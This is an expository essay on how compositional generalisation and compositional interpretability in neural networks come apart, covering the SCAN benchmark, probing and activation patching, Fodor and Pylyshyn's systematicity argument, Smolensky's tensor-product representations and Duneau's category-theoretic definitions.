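# Compositional generalisation and compositional interpretability in neural networks: how the two properties come apart

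## Parts, rules and unseen combinations: the terms of the question

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by presenting examples and adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs match the desired ones. Compositional generalisation is a network's ability to behave correctly on new combinations of parts and rules that each occurred in its training. A network has compositional interpretability if people can understand it by examining its parts and how they fit together. Researchers disagree about whether a network with one property also has the other. It is natural to expect so, because both ideas assume that something complicated may be divided into simpler pieces.

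Experimenters divide their examples into a training set, used to set the network's weights, and a held-out test set. A network that has only stored its training examples will do badly on the test set, so accuracy there measures generalisation. The division is usually random, so most test examples closely resemble some training examples. Testing compositional generalisation requires deliberately leaving certain combinations out of the training set.

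Between its input and output, a network computes lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The list that represents a given input, or part of it, is called a hidden representation. Anyone with access to the network can print out this list, but the numbers are hard to interpret because they have no labels.

### The principle of compositionality

The word "compositional" comes from the study of language, where the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, use the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". "The" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, "sleeps" and "quietly" into another, and those two combine into the meaning of the sentence. The principle would explain why someone who understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how puppies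 resemble kittens, also understands "the puppy sleeps". This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called systematicity. Productivity is the related ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen before.

The principle does not specify what the parts are. Nefdt and Potts point out that an analyst may treat "a lot of" as a single unit, or split "sleeps" into "sleep" plus present tense. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) observe in *Compositionality decomposed* that someone could even treat every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning without violating the principle. The principle therefore has content only once someone has fixed a syntax (a set of basic parts and rules for joining them) and a semantics (what the parts and their combinations mean or compute). Hupkes and colleagues add that the principle concerns languages. It does not settle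 what would make a speaker of a language, or a network that processes one, compositional.

### A miniature language

Artificial languages avoid some of this trouble because their inventors choose the syntax and semantics. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known example, the SCAN dataset. Its inputs are commands in a small subset of English, and its outputs are sequences of actions.

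| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk after jump twice | JUMP JUMP WALK |

Thirteen words and six actions give 20,910 commands, and short rules determine the one correct answer to each. The command "*x* twice" means doing *x* two times, and "*x* after *y*" means doing *y* first, whatever actions the phrases *x* and *y* stand for. A person who knows these rules and learns a new verb, "dax", can carry out "dax twice" immediately.

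Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. An encoder turns the command into a hidden representation, and a decoder produces the actions from it one by one. These networks are tiny compared with present language models. On a random split, with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. A second split tested productivity by training on commands needing at most 22 actions and testing on those needing 24 to 48. The best network on this split got 20.8% of the test commands right.

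The third split made SCAN famous. The training set contained "jump" by itself, repeated many times, and every command built from the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk and look". The test set contained the composed commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network scored 1.2%. The failure was also visible in the hidden representations, which Lake and Baroni compared by cosine, a measure of similarity that is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. In a typical run of the network they analysed most closely, "run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

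One objection to this split is that a learner that has only seen "jump" alone might reasonably conclude that it is a different sort of word that does not combine with others. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) therefore held out combinations of words that had each appeared in many other combinations during training. In their "around right" split, training included "walk right", "jump left" and "jump around left", but no command that combined a verb with "around right". Every word in "jump around right" was familiar, and so was its role, but accuracy on the held-out commands was 2.46%. When they instead removed only the commands containing "jump around right", and left "walk around right" and similar commands in training, accuracy was 98.43%.

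The gap between those two figures shows why the choice of syntax matters. In the easier condition a network can treat "around right" as a single part and attach a different verb to it, whereas in the harder condition it has to combine "around" and "right" itself. "Jump around right" is unseen in both conditions, but the parts to be combined are different. Anyone who claims that a network generalises compositionally therefore has to state which parts and rules they mean, and what the training set contained.

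The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, reports that a convolutional network, which has no recurrence, reached 69.2% on the "jump" split and 56.7% on "around right". The system in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) found a set of explicit rules that solves SCAN. The design of the held-out split has lasted. Every part occurs in training, and the test consists of combinations that do not.

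### Two properties, two kinds of evidence

Compositional generalisation concerns a network's outputs. An experimenter enters a command such as "jump around right" and checks whether the network produces the correct actions. This doesn't require examining the network's internals, and two networks that give identical answers get identical scores even if they compute those answers differently.

Compositional interpretability concerns what people can learn from the inside. It asks for some division of the network into pieces, an account of what each piece does and how the pieces connect, and a person who ends up understanding the whole by way of that account. The last requirement is easy to forget. A network might compute its answers from well-defined pieces that match no category a human being has a word for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of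 methods for studying the internal workings of networks, allow for such pieces explicitly. They also propose a way to measure whether an explanation has done a person any good. Show people the explanation, ask them to predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen, and compare them with people who had no explanation:

utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without)

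For SCAN, this would mean giving someone an account of the network's parts and asking them to predict its output for "look around right". The prediction is right if it matches what the network actually does, so someone who correctly predicts a mistake has understood the network.

### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a property from a network's hidden representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the representation of each input at some layer. The researcher labels each input with the property of interest, for instance whether the command contains "left" or "right", and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the recorded representation. The property is decodable if the classifier succeeds on inputs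 it has not seen.

A probe may succeed because of what it learns itself rather than what the network represents. A flexible enough classifier can memorise its examples, and probes can recover a good deal even from the representations of a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang, whose remedy Belinkov describes, train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. They call the difference selectivity. It tends to be high for linear probes, which can only draw a straight boundary through the data, and low for more complex probes, even when their raw accuracy is high.

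These controls don't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property was irrelevant to the task, and probes could still learn to predict that property. Low probe accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form too complex for the probe. Probes are also limited to the properties researchers choose to test for.

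**Causal interventions.** Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing the state and observing the output. The crudest method is to set some units to zero. Baroni describes a study by Lakretz and colleagues, who found that a very few units in a network trained on ordinary text encoded whether a distant subject was singular or plural. When those units were set to zero, the network's accuracy in matching verbs to subjects fell towards chance.

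A finer method, activation patching, transplants a state from one run into another. Suppose a SCAN network correctly executes both "jump twice" and "jump thrice". Record one component's activity during "jump twice", run "jump thrice", and overwrite the same component with the recorded values. If the output drops from three jumps to two, that component carries the count and the rest of the network acts on it. Barez and colleagues give the general measure:

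effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

S is the component and M is any score computed from the output, such as the network's preference for the correct next action.

A third version removes a property in place of swapping it. If a probe has found that the direction *w* in the space of representations separates "left" from "right", the experimenter subtracts from each representation *h* the portion lying along *w*:

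h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Such removals have had mixed results. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property need not harm the network much, even when a probe can read that property with high accuracy. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust representations of grammatical number, and this improved a network's performance on sentences built to test agreement.

If intervening on a component changes the network's output, that is good evidence that the network uses the component on the inputs tested. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information or reach the answer by another route. Removing a component can also remove something else, in which case the damage has a different cause from the one the experimenter had in mind.

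A circuit is a subnetwork of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Probes and single interventions examine one state at a time, while a circuit search looks for the whole subnetwork. One automatic method described by Barez and colleagues starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn. It deletes connections whose patching changes the score by less than a chosen threshold and keeps the rest. Researchers then test whether the circuit is necessary by disabling it and checking whether the behaviour suffers. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep the circuit, replace the activity of everything outside it with values from a run on an altered input, and check whether the behaviour survives.

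Few circuits pass both checks while also being small. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour. The search also needs a dataset that defines the behaviour beforehand, so a circuit for "around" found on one collection of commands is evidence only about that collection. Even once a circuit is found, somebody still has to work out what each component does before it explains the behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the same methods, warns that one circuit can have several interpretations. One way to find out whether any of them helps a person predict the network is to give that person the prediction test above.

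### Four possible cases

Compositional generalisation concerns a network's outputs, while compositional interpretability concerns what people can learn from its internals, so a network can have both properties, either one alone, or neither. The networks in this table are hypothetical, and all are trained on SCAN without any "around right" commands.

| | People can understand it through its parts | People cannot |
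|---|---|---|
| **Correct on unseen combinations** | One component handles each verb, one each direction and one each modifier. A reader who has studied them foresees the answer to "jump around right", and the network gives it. | The network executes every held-out command perfectly. Its computation is smeared across all its units, and no division anyone has tried yields pieces a person can follow. |
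| **Wrong on unseen combinations** | The network is a legible list of phrases with an action sequence for each. "Around left" has an entry and "around right" has none. A reader can tell in advance which commands will fail. | The network has absorbed its training commands in a tangle of weights. It fails on "jump around right" and "walk around right" in different ways, and nobody can say why. |

The lower left case is possible because a mechanism can be clear and still wrong. It tends to surprise people because "compositional" sounds like praise and they associate readable networks with good ones. Real networks will fall between the cells, since both properties come in degrees. For example, Lake and Baroni's best network on the "jump" split got 38.3% of the composed "jump" commands right when its training included eight of them, and 88.4% when it included thirty-two.

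## The view that systematic behaviour requires structured representations

An older view in cognitive science holds that anything able to handle new combinations reliably must have internal states with parts that correspond to the parts of whatever it is dealing with. On this view, the two properties are less independent than those four cases suggest. A network that executes every held-out SCAN command would have to contain one part that stands for "around" and another that stands for "right", even if nobody had found them.

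Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic case for this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were writing about the human mind and arguing against connectionists, who modelled it as a network of simple connected units. The networks of the time were tiny, but the argument concerns what kind of thing a network is, so building bigger ones does not by itself answer it.

### What counts as structure

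Both sides accepted that a mind has internal states that represent things, but they disagreed about how those states relate to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe connectionists as recognising one basic relation, causation, by which one node of the network excites or inhibits another. They use "Classical" for theorists who model the mind on a symbol-processing computer and who also recognise the relation of part to whole.

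Their illustration is the inference from "A and B" to "A". In a small network, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". A symbol machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. Both machines reach the right answer, but only the expression "A&B" on the tape contains the expression "A". The node labelled "A&B" has no parts. Researchers wrote its label for their own convenience, and the network would behave the same way without it.

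Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical system by two conditions. First, some of its representations contain others as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that arrangement, so a single rule covers every expression of a given form. For example, the rule that turns P&Q into P also applies to "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally. The parts must be physical states of the system, and those states must cause its behaviour, so a system that stores structured expressions but ignores their structure is not Classical.

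### The argument from families of abilities

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that we never meet English speakers who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. They compare real speakers with someone who learns a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. That person could learn the line for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each line is learned separately. People do learn vocabulary this way, and can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but with grammar, the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones.

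Constituents, the parts from which a sentence is built, would explain the families. English allows a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Anyone who knows this can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single sign with no parts, understanding one would give no reason to expect understanding of another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" gives no reason to expect knowledge of "tree". The explanation also requires the parts to keep roughly the same meaning from sentence to sentence. Idioms don't fit into these families because their words lose their usual meanings. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

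Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the argument from language to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals probably show the same pattern, though they call this an empirical question. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn the reverse. So the explanation for sentences ought to apply to thoughts too. The mental states for two such related thoughts must have the same parts in different arrangements, and a system of such states amounts to a "language of thought".

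A network of the kind they describe has nothing that plays this role. The presence of one node does not determine which other nodes exist, so the network's abilities could have gaps anywhere. For example, it might infer "A" from three or five items joined by "and", but not from four or six. Minds do not have gaps like that, so Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that minds are not networks of that kind at the level of thoughts.

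They argued from systematicity rather than from productivity, the ability to understand infinitely many sentences, which linguists had argued from for decades. A connectionist could deny that anyone has that ability, even in principle, because nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences. It is much harder to deny that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John".

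### The challenge to networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a connectionist cannot explain why minds are systematic by choosing to build only systematic networks, such as ones that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". They ask for a mechanism that guarantees systematicity, and say that the only known one is Classical structure. They accept that a network can have such structure, because engineers can wire one to work as a Turing machine, the abstract model of a symbol-processing computer. In that case, they think, the symbols explain the systematicity and the network is only the hardware.

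The challenge is therefore to explain why a network that has one ability also has related ones, and to do so without implementing a Classical machine. The name "challenge" came slightly later, and Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace it to a 1990 paper by Fodor and McLaughlin. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language of thought.

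The second clause matters a great deal to someone who wants a new theory of the mind, but much less to someone who wants to know whether a network that generalises can be understood through its parts. A network that "merely" implements a symbol machine would be very welcome for that second purpose, because it would have parts that researchers could look for.

### Hadley's three levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe abilities that a mind has, but do not specify how much it may have seen while acquiring them. This matters for networks that learn from examples, because a network trained on sentences with "Mary" in every position has to generalise much less than one trained with "Mary" in only one. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, therefore graded systematicity by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences, and published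 a revised scheme in 1994. The example for the weak level below is from Vegner and colleagues, and the other two rows extend it with the same names.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | The combination. "Mary" has already been a subject and "John" an object. |
| Quasi | The same three, and: Jim knows that John loves Mary. | Jim knows that Mary loves John. | The combination, now inside an embedded clause. Each word in the clause has held the same position in a simple sentence. |
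| Strong | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. John loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | The position. "Mary" has only ever been an object. |

The weak and strong rows use the same test sentence and differ only in the training set. Hadley's 1992 version of the strong level required only simple sentences. The 1994 version, as Vegner and colleagues report it, also covers embedded clauses, so the network in the last row would also have to handle "Jim knows that Mary loves John".

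Hadley argues that people reach the strong level at a young age. A child at the zoo hears "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, despite never having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

Networks that seemed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn look weaker by this measure. St. John and McClelland trained a network to assign meanings to active and passive sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs. They trained it on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences, and it got 97% of the remaining 250 right. Hadley assumes that they chose the test sentences at random and calculates that any given noun appears in any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For the network never to have seen the noun there in training, all 200 would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is close to impossible. So the training set almost certainly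 had every word in every position, and the 97% score is evidence only of weak systematicity.

### Behaviour as evidence about representations

Hadley's levels classify systems by their behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about internal representations. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural from representational systematicity, and argue that research on neural networks has drifted from the representational kind to the behavioural kind. Many later benchmarks cite the 1988 paper and are presented as taking up its challenge, but they test behavioural systematicity because they score outputs.

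Psychologists face the same problem because they also study hidden abilities through tasks. In one task, an animal sees two identical red shapes and then chooses between a pair of identical blue shapes and a mixed pair. Researchers took the choice of the identical pair as a sign that the animal grasped the relation "same". Young and colleagues later showed that certain animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained, which does not require grasping the relation. Subjects can also fail a task despite having the ability it is meant to test. An infant who does not look for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be distracted or bored.

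According to Vegner and colleagues, what we can infer about a network's internals from a test result depends on whether the test was valid, meaning that only a system with the intended level of systematicity could pass it.

If a test of systematicity is not valid, we can't infer anything about a network's representations from its result. The network may have passed by using a shortcut, or failed because of a quirk in the data unrelated to combining parts. Vegner and colleagues judge that many well-known benchmarks test a weaker level of systematicity than people suppose.

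If the test is valid and the network passes, we can conclude that the network has systematic representations only if we accept Fodor and Pylyshyn's thesis, because nothing else connects the behaviour to the internal representations. The result therefore cannot support the thesis itself. Testing the thesis requires examining the network by other means.

If the network fails a valid test, it may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. The second explanation becomes more plausible as systems gain more components, since one part might represent a sentence systematically and a later part might distort that representation before the output. Deciding between the two explanations again requires examining the weights and activations. Vegner and colleagues find mixed evidence from inside Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

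### How to refute it

Fodor and Pylyshyn infer structured representations because these explain systematic behaviour and there "don't seem to be any others on offer". That inference holds only as long as there is no rival explanation. If systematic behaviour *requires* structured representations, then one systematic network without them would be enough to refute the view. Vegner and colleagues say that finding such a network would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

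A counterexample to this view would be hard to recognise. The network would have to be as systematic as people are, and Hadley argues that St. John and McClelland's is not. Someone would also have to show that its representations have no constituents, and a failure to find any might only mean that the search used the wrong method. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably add that the network's systematicity must not be accidental, since they asked for a mechanism that produces systematic minds every time.

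That last demand is also a problem for their side. "John" and "the girl" can change places because English grammar treats both as noun phrases. A programmer could write a symbol-processing program in which "John" may only be a subject. The program would have constituents and rules that respond to structure, but it would also have the kind of gap that minds are supposed never to have. Constituents make systematicity easy to explain, but they don't guarantee it without the right kind of grammar.

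The first premise is not quite secure either. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Baroni notes that in many parts of language, speakers extend a pattern to some new cases but not others, and that producing endless new expressions does not by itself require systematic rules. Baroni also describes an experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues gave a network pairs of nonsense sentences, one with correct subject-verb agreement and one without. In Italian, the network preferred the correct sentence 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people. As of 2019, Baroni knew of no evidence on whether anything like a system of compositional rules lay behind the network's near-human performance.

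Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument must be flawed because it rules out too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that the nodes have no constituents in a network with one unit per concept, and add that nothing changes if each node is really a pattern spread over many units. Those two cases cover every network, so if the argument works, no network can have representations with constituents. But Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network wired up as a Turing machine can have them, and nothing in their argument exempts such a network.

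Chalmers thinks the argument fails at the step from single units to patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that a pattern spread over many units *can* be as unstructured as a single node, but they needed to show that it *must* be. Chalmers also considers reading the argument as a general claim, not specific to networks, that only Classical systems can have this kind of meaning. That version doesn't rule out the Turing machine, but it assumes its conclusion.

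### Smolensky's distributed constituents

If patterns can have constituents, it should be possible to give an example. The difficulty is representing who does what. A network that represents "John loves Mary" by switching on one unit each for John, loving and Mary will represent "Mary loves John" in exactly the same way. Separate units for John-as-lover and John-as-loved would distinguish the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already explained why this solution fails. The two John units have no more in common with each other than either has with a unit for having a handle. Units for agents and patients also cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both sentences have the same agents and patients. Adding a unit for every such case would take about as many units as the language has sentences.

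Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, published the same year, describes a way round both problems. Take a pattern of numbers for each filler (John, Mary) and another for each role (lover, loved). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the one by every number in the other, an operation known as the tensor product and written ⊗. To represent the whole sentence, add the bindings together on the same units:

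sentence = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

This example uses invented numbers and omits the verb. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). John ⊗ lover is then (1, 1, 2, 2) and Mary ⊗ loved is (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents "John loves Mary". "Mary loves John" is (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two sentences have different vectors.

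To find the lover, we take the four numbers of "John loves Mary" in pairs, (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiply each pair by the lover role, add the products and halve the sum. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is exactly John. The loved role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Mary. This simple method works because the two role patterns are at right angles. Smolensky shows that exact extraction is possible whenever the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He also describes a network that does both binding and extraction. A role can itself be a binding, so the approach extends to structures within structures.

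John is thus present in both sentences in a way that the unit for John-as-lover is not. Chalmers counts this among the models that escape the 1988 argument, and also reports an experiment in which distributed representations supported operations that depend on structure. The Classicists Fodor and McLaughlin held that distributed representations could not support such operations or, if they could, would merely implement Classical ideas. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still argued that Smolensky's solution did not work, and described the vectors as encoding Classical trees. The difficulty is that John's pattern, (1, 2), does not occur in (4, −2, 3, 1), and nor does anything like it. John is therefore not a constituent under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, which requires constituents to be literal pieces of the representation. He does count as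 one if it is enough that the rest of the network can recover John exactly and act on the result.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue that structured representation cannot be the main point of disagreement with connectionists, because connectionists build structured representations too. Smolensky's construction refutes only a narrow version of the view, on which the parts of a representation must sit side by side like words on a page. A broader version survives, on which systematic behaviour needs constituents that can be recovered in some way. This version may be too easy to satisfy, since a flexible probe can recover a good deal even from a network with random weights. It therefore has to require that the extraction be simple and that the network itself use what is extracted. Smolensky's method is also a design, so it doesn't show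 whether networks trained on examples arrive at anything like it.

### Existing structure and readable structure

Even if the broad version is true, and every network that generalises compositionally has constituents inside it, it doesn't follow that people can understand every such network through its parts.

John is not recognisable in the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1). Smolensky remarks that when the filler and role patterns are not especially simple, the bound pattern will not be "particularly visually informative". The numbers also do not determine a unique division into fillers and roles. If the roles are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers divide just as exactly into the fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1), which are neither John nor Mary. Only the way the rest of the network uses the pattern can favour one division over the other, and finding that out takes causal interventions of the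 sort described earlier. Real networks are harder to analyse because they have far more numbers and researchers do not know the roles in advance.

Even the right division into parts might not help much. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposes that the variables in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly say that the features networks learn from statistics need not match any English word. Their 1988 argument requires only that constituents recur from one thought to the next and cause what happens, and a part can do both without matching anything people have a name for.

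Finding components that people can read also does not prove that the network processes its inputs systematically, as Vegner and colleagues warn.

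## The view that the two properties are separate and meet only under a shared syntax

Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to infer the structure of a mind from its behaviour. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, instead defines compositional generalisation (a property of behaviour) and compositional interpretability (a property of structure) separately, then asks when they go together. On Duneau's account, a model can have either property without the other. Each property holds only relative to some syntax, and the two support each other only when they share a syntax.

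Duneau works on DisCoCirc, a method of building models of text by connecting one component per word according to the grammar, but the definitions are meant to apply to any kind of model. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with processes and ways of joining them.

### Syntax, semantics and functors

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), describe a category as a collection of objects and processes between them. In diagrams, the objects are wires and the processes are boxes. Two boxes can be connected if the output wire of one matches the input wire of the other.

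A syntax, in this sense, is a set of boxes and wires, along with every diagram they can form. For SCAN, one box might be "jump left" and another "twice", and the diagram for "jump left twice" plugs the first into the second. The syntax also contains diagrams for fragments that aren't commands on their own, such as "twice". The semantics belongs to a different category, whose processes are computations on action sequences. There, "jump left" is the process that produces LTURN JUMP, and "twice" is the process that takes any sequence and produces it two times in a row.

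A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves the way processes are joined. If g is a functor, then

g(jump left ; twice) = g(jump left) ; g(twice)

where the semicolon means "followed by". On the left, we join the words and then find the meaning of the result. On the right, we find the meaning of each part and run one after the other, which gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. A functor has to make the two sides equal for every diagram. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) presents semantics in general as a functor that computes the meaning of a compound expression from the meanings of its basic operations. The principle of compositionality then becomes an equation that people can check.

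### Syntactic and semantic compositionality

Duneau treats a model M as a map from sentences to answers. The sentences form a bare list with no structure, so at this stage M may assign answers in any way at all. Structure comes in with two further maps. The parse, e, takes each sentence to its diagram, and a functor, g, takes each diagram to a computation. A model is *syntactically compositional* relative to e if

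M = e ; g

for some g that we have explicitly. Analysing the model then amounts to analysing e and g. Because g must give a value to every diagram, it also gives values to fragments, so a researcher can run "twice" alone and see what it does to various inputs.

A model is *semantically compositional* if such a g exists, whether or not anyone can write it down. A network trained on SCAN might behave exactly as if it composed its answers, even if nobody can test it on "twice" alone. Duneau points out that showing two functions are equal is hard in general, so g may be very difficult to find even when it exists.

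Neither kind of compositionality implies that the answers are correct. A model that always swaps "left" and "right", and so executes "jump left" as RTURN JUMP, still has a valid g but uses the wrong values for those two words.

### The two definitions

Let ∇ stand for the correct answers to a task, and suppose that ∇ is semantically compositional relative to a syntax e_∇. The parses of the sentences in a training set Σ use certain parts and rules. The *compositional closure* of the training set, written Σ\*, contains every sentence whose parse uses only those parts and rules. Under Duneau's Definition 1, a model compositionally generalises over e_∇ when

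M = ∇ on Σ ensures that M = ∇ on Σ\*

If the training set includes every part and rule of the language, its closure is the whole language. Trained models rarely match the task perfectly, so Duneau's experiments compare accuracy on the two sets.

A fragment of SCAN shows how large a closure can be. Each command in the fragment combines one of ten simple commands with exactly one of four modifiers. The simple commands are "turn left", "turn right", and each of "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" followed by "left" or "right". Two of the modifiers go in the middle, so "jump left" with "around" becomes "jump around left".

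| Modifier | What it does to a sequence of actions | Result for "jump left" |
|---|---|---|
| opposite | adds an extra copy of the first action at the start | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | performs the whole sequence four times | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| twice | performs the whole sequence two times | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| thrice | performs the whole sequence three times | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |

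Fourteen parts give forty commands. A training set of ten commands can include every part if each simple command appears once and the modifiers are spread across them. Its closure is all forty commands, thirty of which are not in the training set.

Definition 2 uses another syntax, e\*, which divides sentences into parts that mean something to people. A model is compositionally interpretable when it is syntactically compositional relative to e\*. The model's answers can be quite different from the human meanings. For example, a model might answer only yes or no to questions about a story, while its reader thinks about people and rooms. The definition requires the answers and the meanings to go through the same diagrams, so that each box in the model corresponds to something the reader understands. The reader can then explore the model a few boxes at a time.

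### Right answers from a table

Two programs can handle the forty commands. One combines the fourteen parts, and the other is a table with forty rows. They give the same outputs, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. The table is semantically compositional, because the fourteen parts supply a g that reproduces it, but nothing in the table does the job of "twice". A causal intervention can therefore distinguish the programs. Changing "twice" to mean three repetitions in the first program changes the output for ten commands, while changing the table's row for "jump left twice" leaves the other thirty-nine rows unchanged.

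Duneau's formal definition of syntactic compositionality requires only that the model M and the account in terms of parts, e;g, agree on every sentence. Taken literally, it doesn't exclude a lookup table, and Duneau explicitly allows M to be one, or even a team of human annotators. For interpretability, Duneau therefore adds the condition that the model actually runs e;g. Without that condition, e;g could match every answer and still have nothing to do with why the model gave it. Checking the condition in a neural network requires causal interventions.

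A forty-row table is not hard to read, but reading some rows doesn't help with the rest. Someone who has studied thirty rows still has to look up the other ten or work out rules that the table does not use.

Something had to work out the correct answers for the thirty unseen rows, because storing the training commands would fill only ten. For example, somebody could have run the fourteen-part program on every command and then deleted it. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore say that the composing happened earlier. The table separates the two properties in a finished model, but it leaves open whether anything can *learn* to generalise without composing at some stage. It also depends on the language being small. A table for all of SCAN would need 20,910 rows, and no table could cover a language with infinitely many sentences.

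### Readable parts that give wrong answers

In the opposite case, a hypothetical model has one component each for "walk", "look", "then" and "twice". The "then" component joins two sequences, and the "twice" component repeats the last action. The training commands include "walk twice", "look twice" and "walk then look". The model gets them all right, because repeating the last action of a one-action sequence is the same as repeating the whole sequence. The test command is "(walk then look) twice". The correct answer is WALK LOOK WALK LOOK, but the model produces WALK LOOK LOOK.

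This model satisfies Definition 2. Its parts match the words, each part has a one-line description, and anyone who has read the description of "twice" can predict the mistake. It fails Definition 1 because it gets the test command wrong, and that command is in the closure of the training set. Although Lake and Baroni did not let "twice" apply to a joined pair of commands in SCAN, the model would make the same error on SCAN commands. It would execute "turn left twice" correctly, as LTURN LTURN, but "jump left twice" as LTURN JUMP JUMP.

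The example also reveals a gap in Duneau's argument. Duneau holds that once a model and a task are semantically compositional relative to the same syntax, it remains only to show that they agree on a training set whose closure is the whole language. But the model with the faulty "twice" shares its syntax with the task and agrees with it on every training command, and every part appears in its training set. The model still differs from the task in the meaning of one part, and single actions cannot reveal that difference. The training set must contain each part in enough different contexts to determine its meaning, which is a stronger requirement than having the right closure. A shared syntax therefore does not guarantee correct generalisation, but it does narrow the possible causes of an error to the meanings of particular parts.

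### When the two syntaxes match and when they differ

If e_∇ and e\* are the same, people study the same parts that the task recombines. A researcher who knows what each of the fourteen components does can therefore work out all forty answers, including the thirty that were not used in training. A single correction to "twice" also corrects every command that contains it.

An example in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (Zadrozny, 1994) shows that two syntaxes for the same expressions can differ in whether a simple rule gives the value of the whole from the values of its parts. We can split the numeral 305 by taking off its last digit, which leaves 30 and 5, or its first digit, which leaves 3 and 05. With the last-digit split, the value follows from a simple rule, 10 × 30 + 5. With the first-digit split, Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two pieces always gives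 the right answer. The same split divides 35 into 3 and 5, and since 05 and 5 both have the value five, any rule that uses only the values must give 305 and 35 the same answer.

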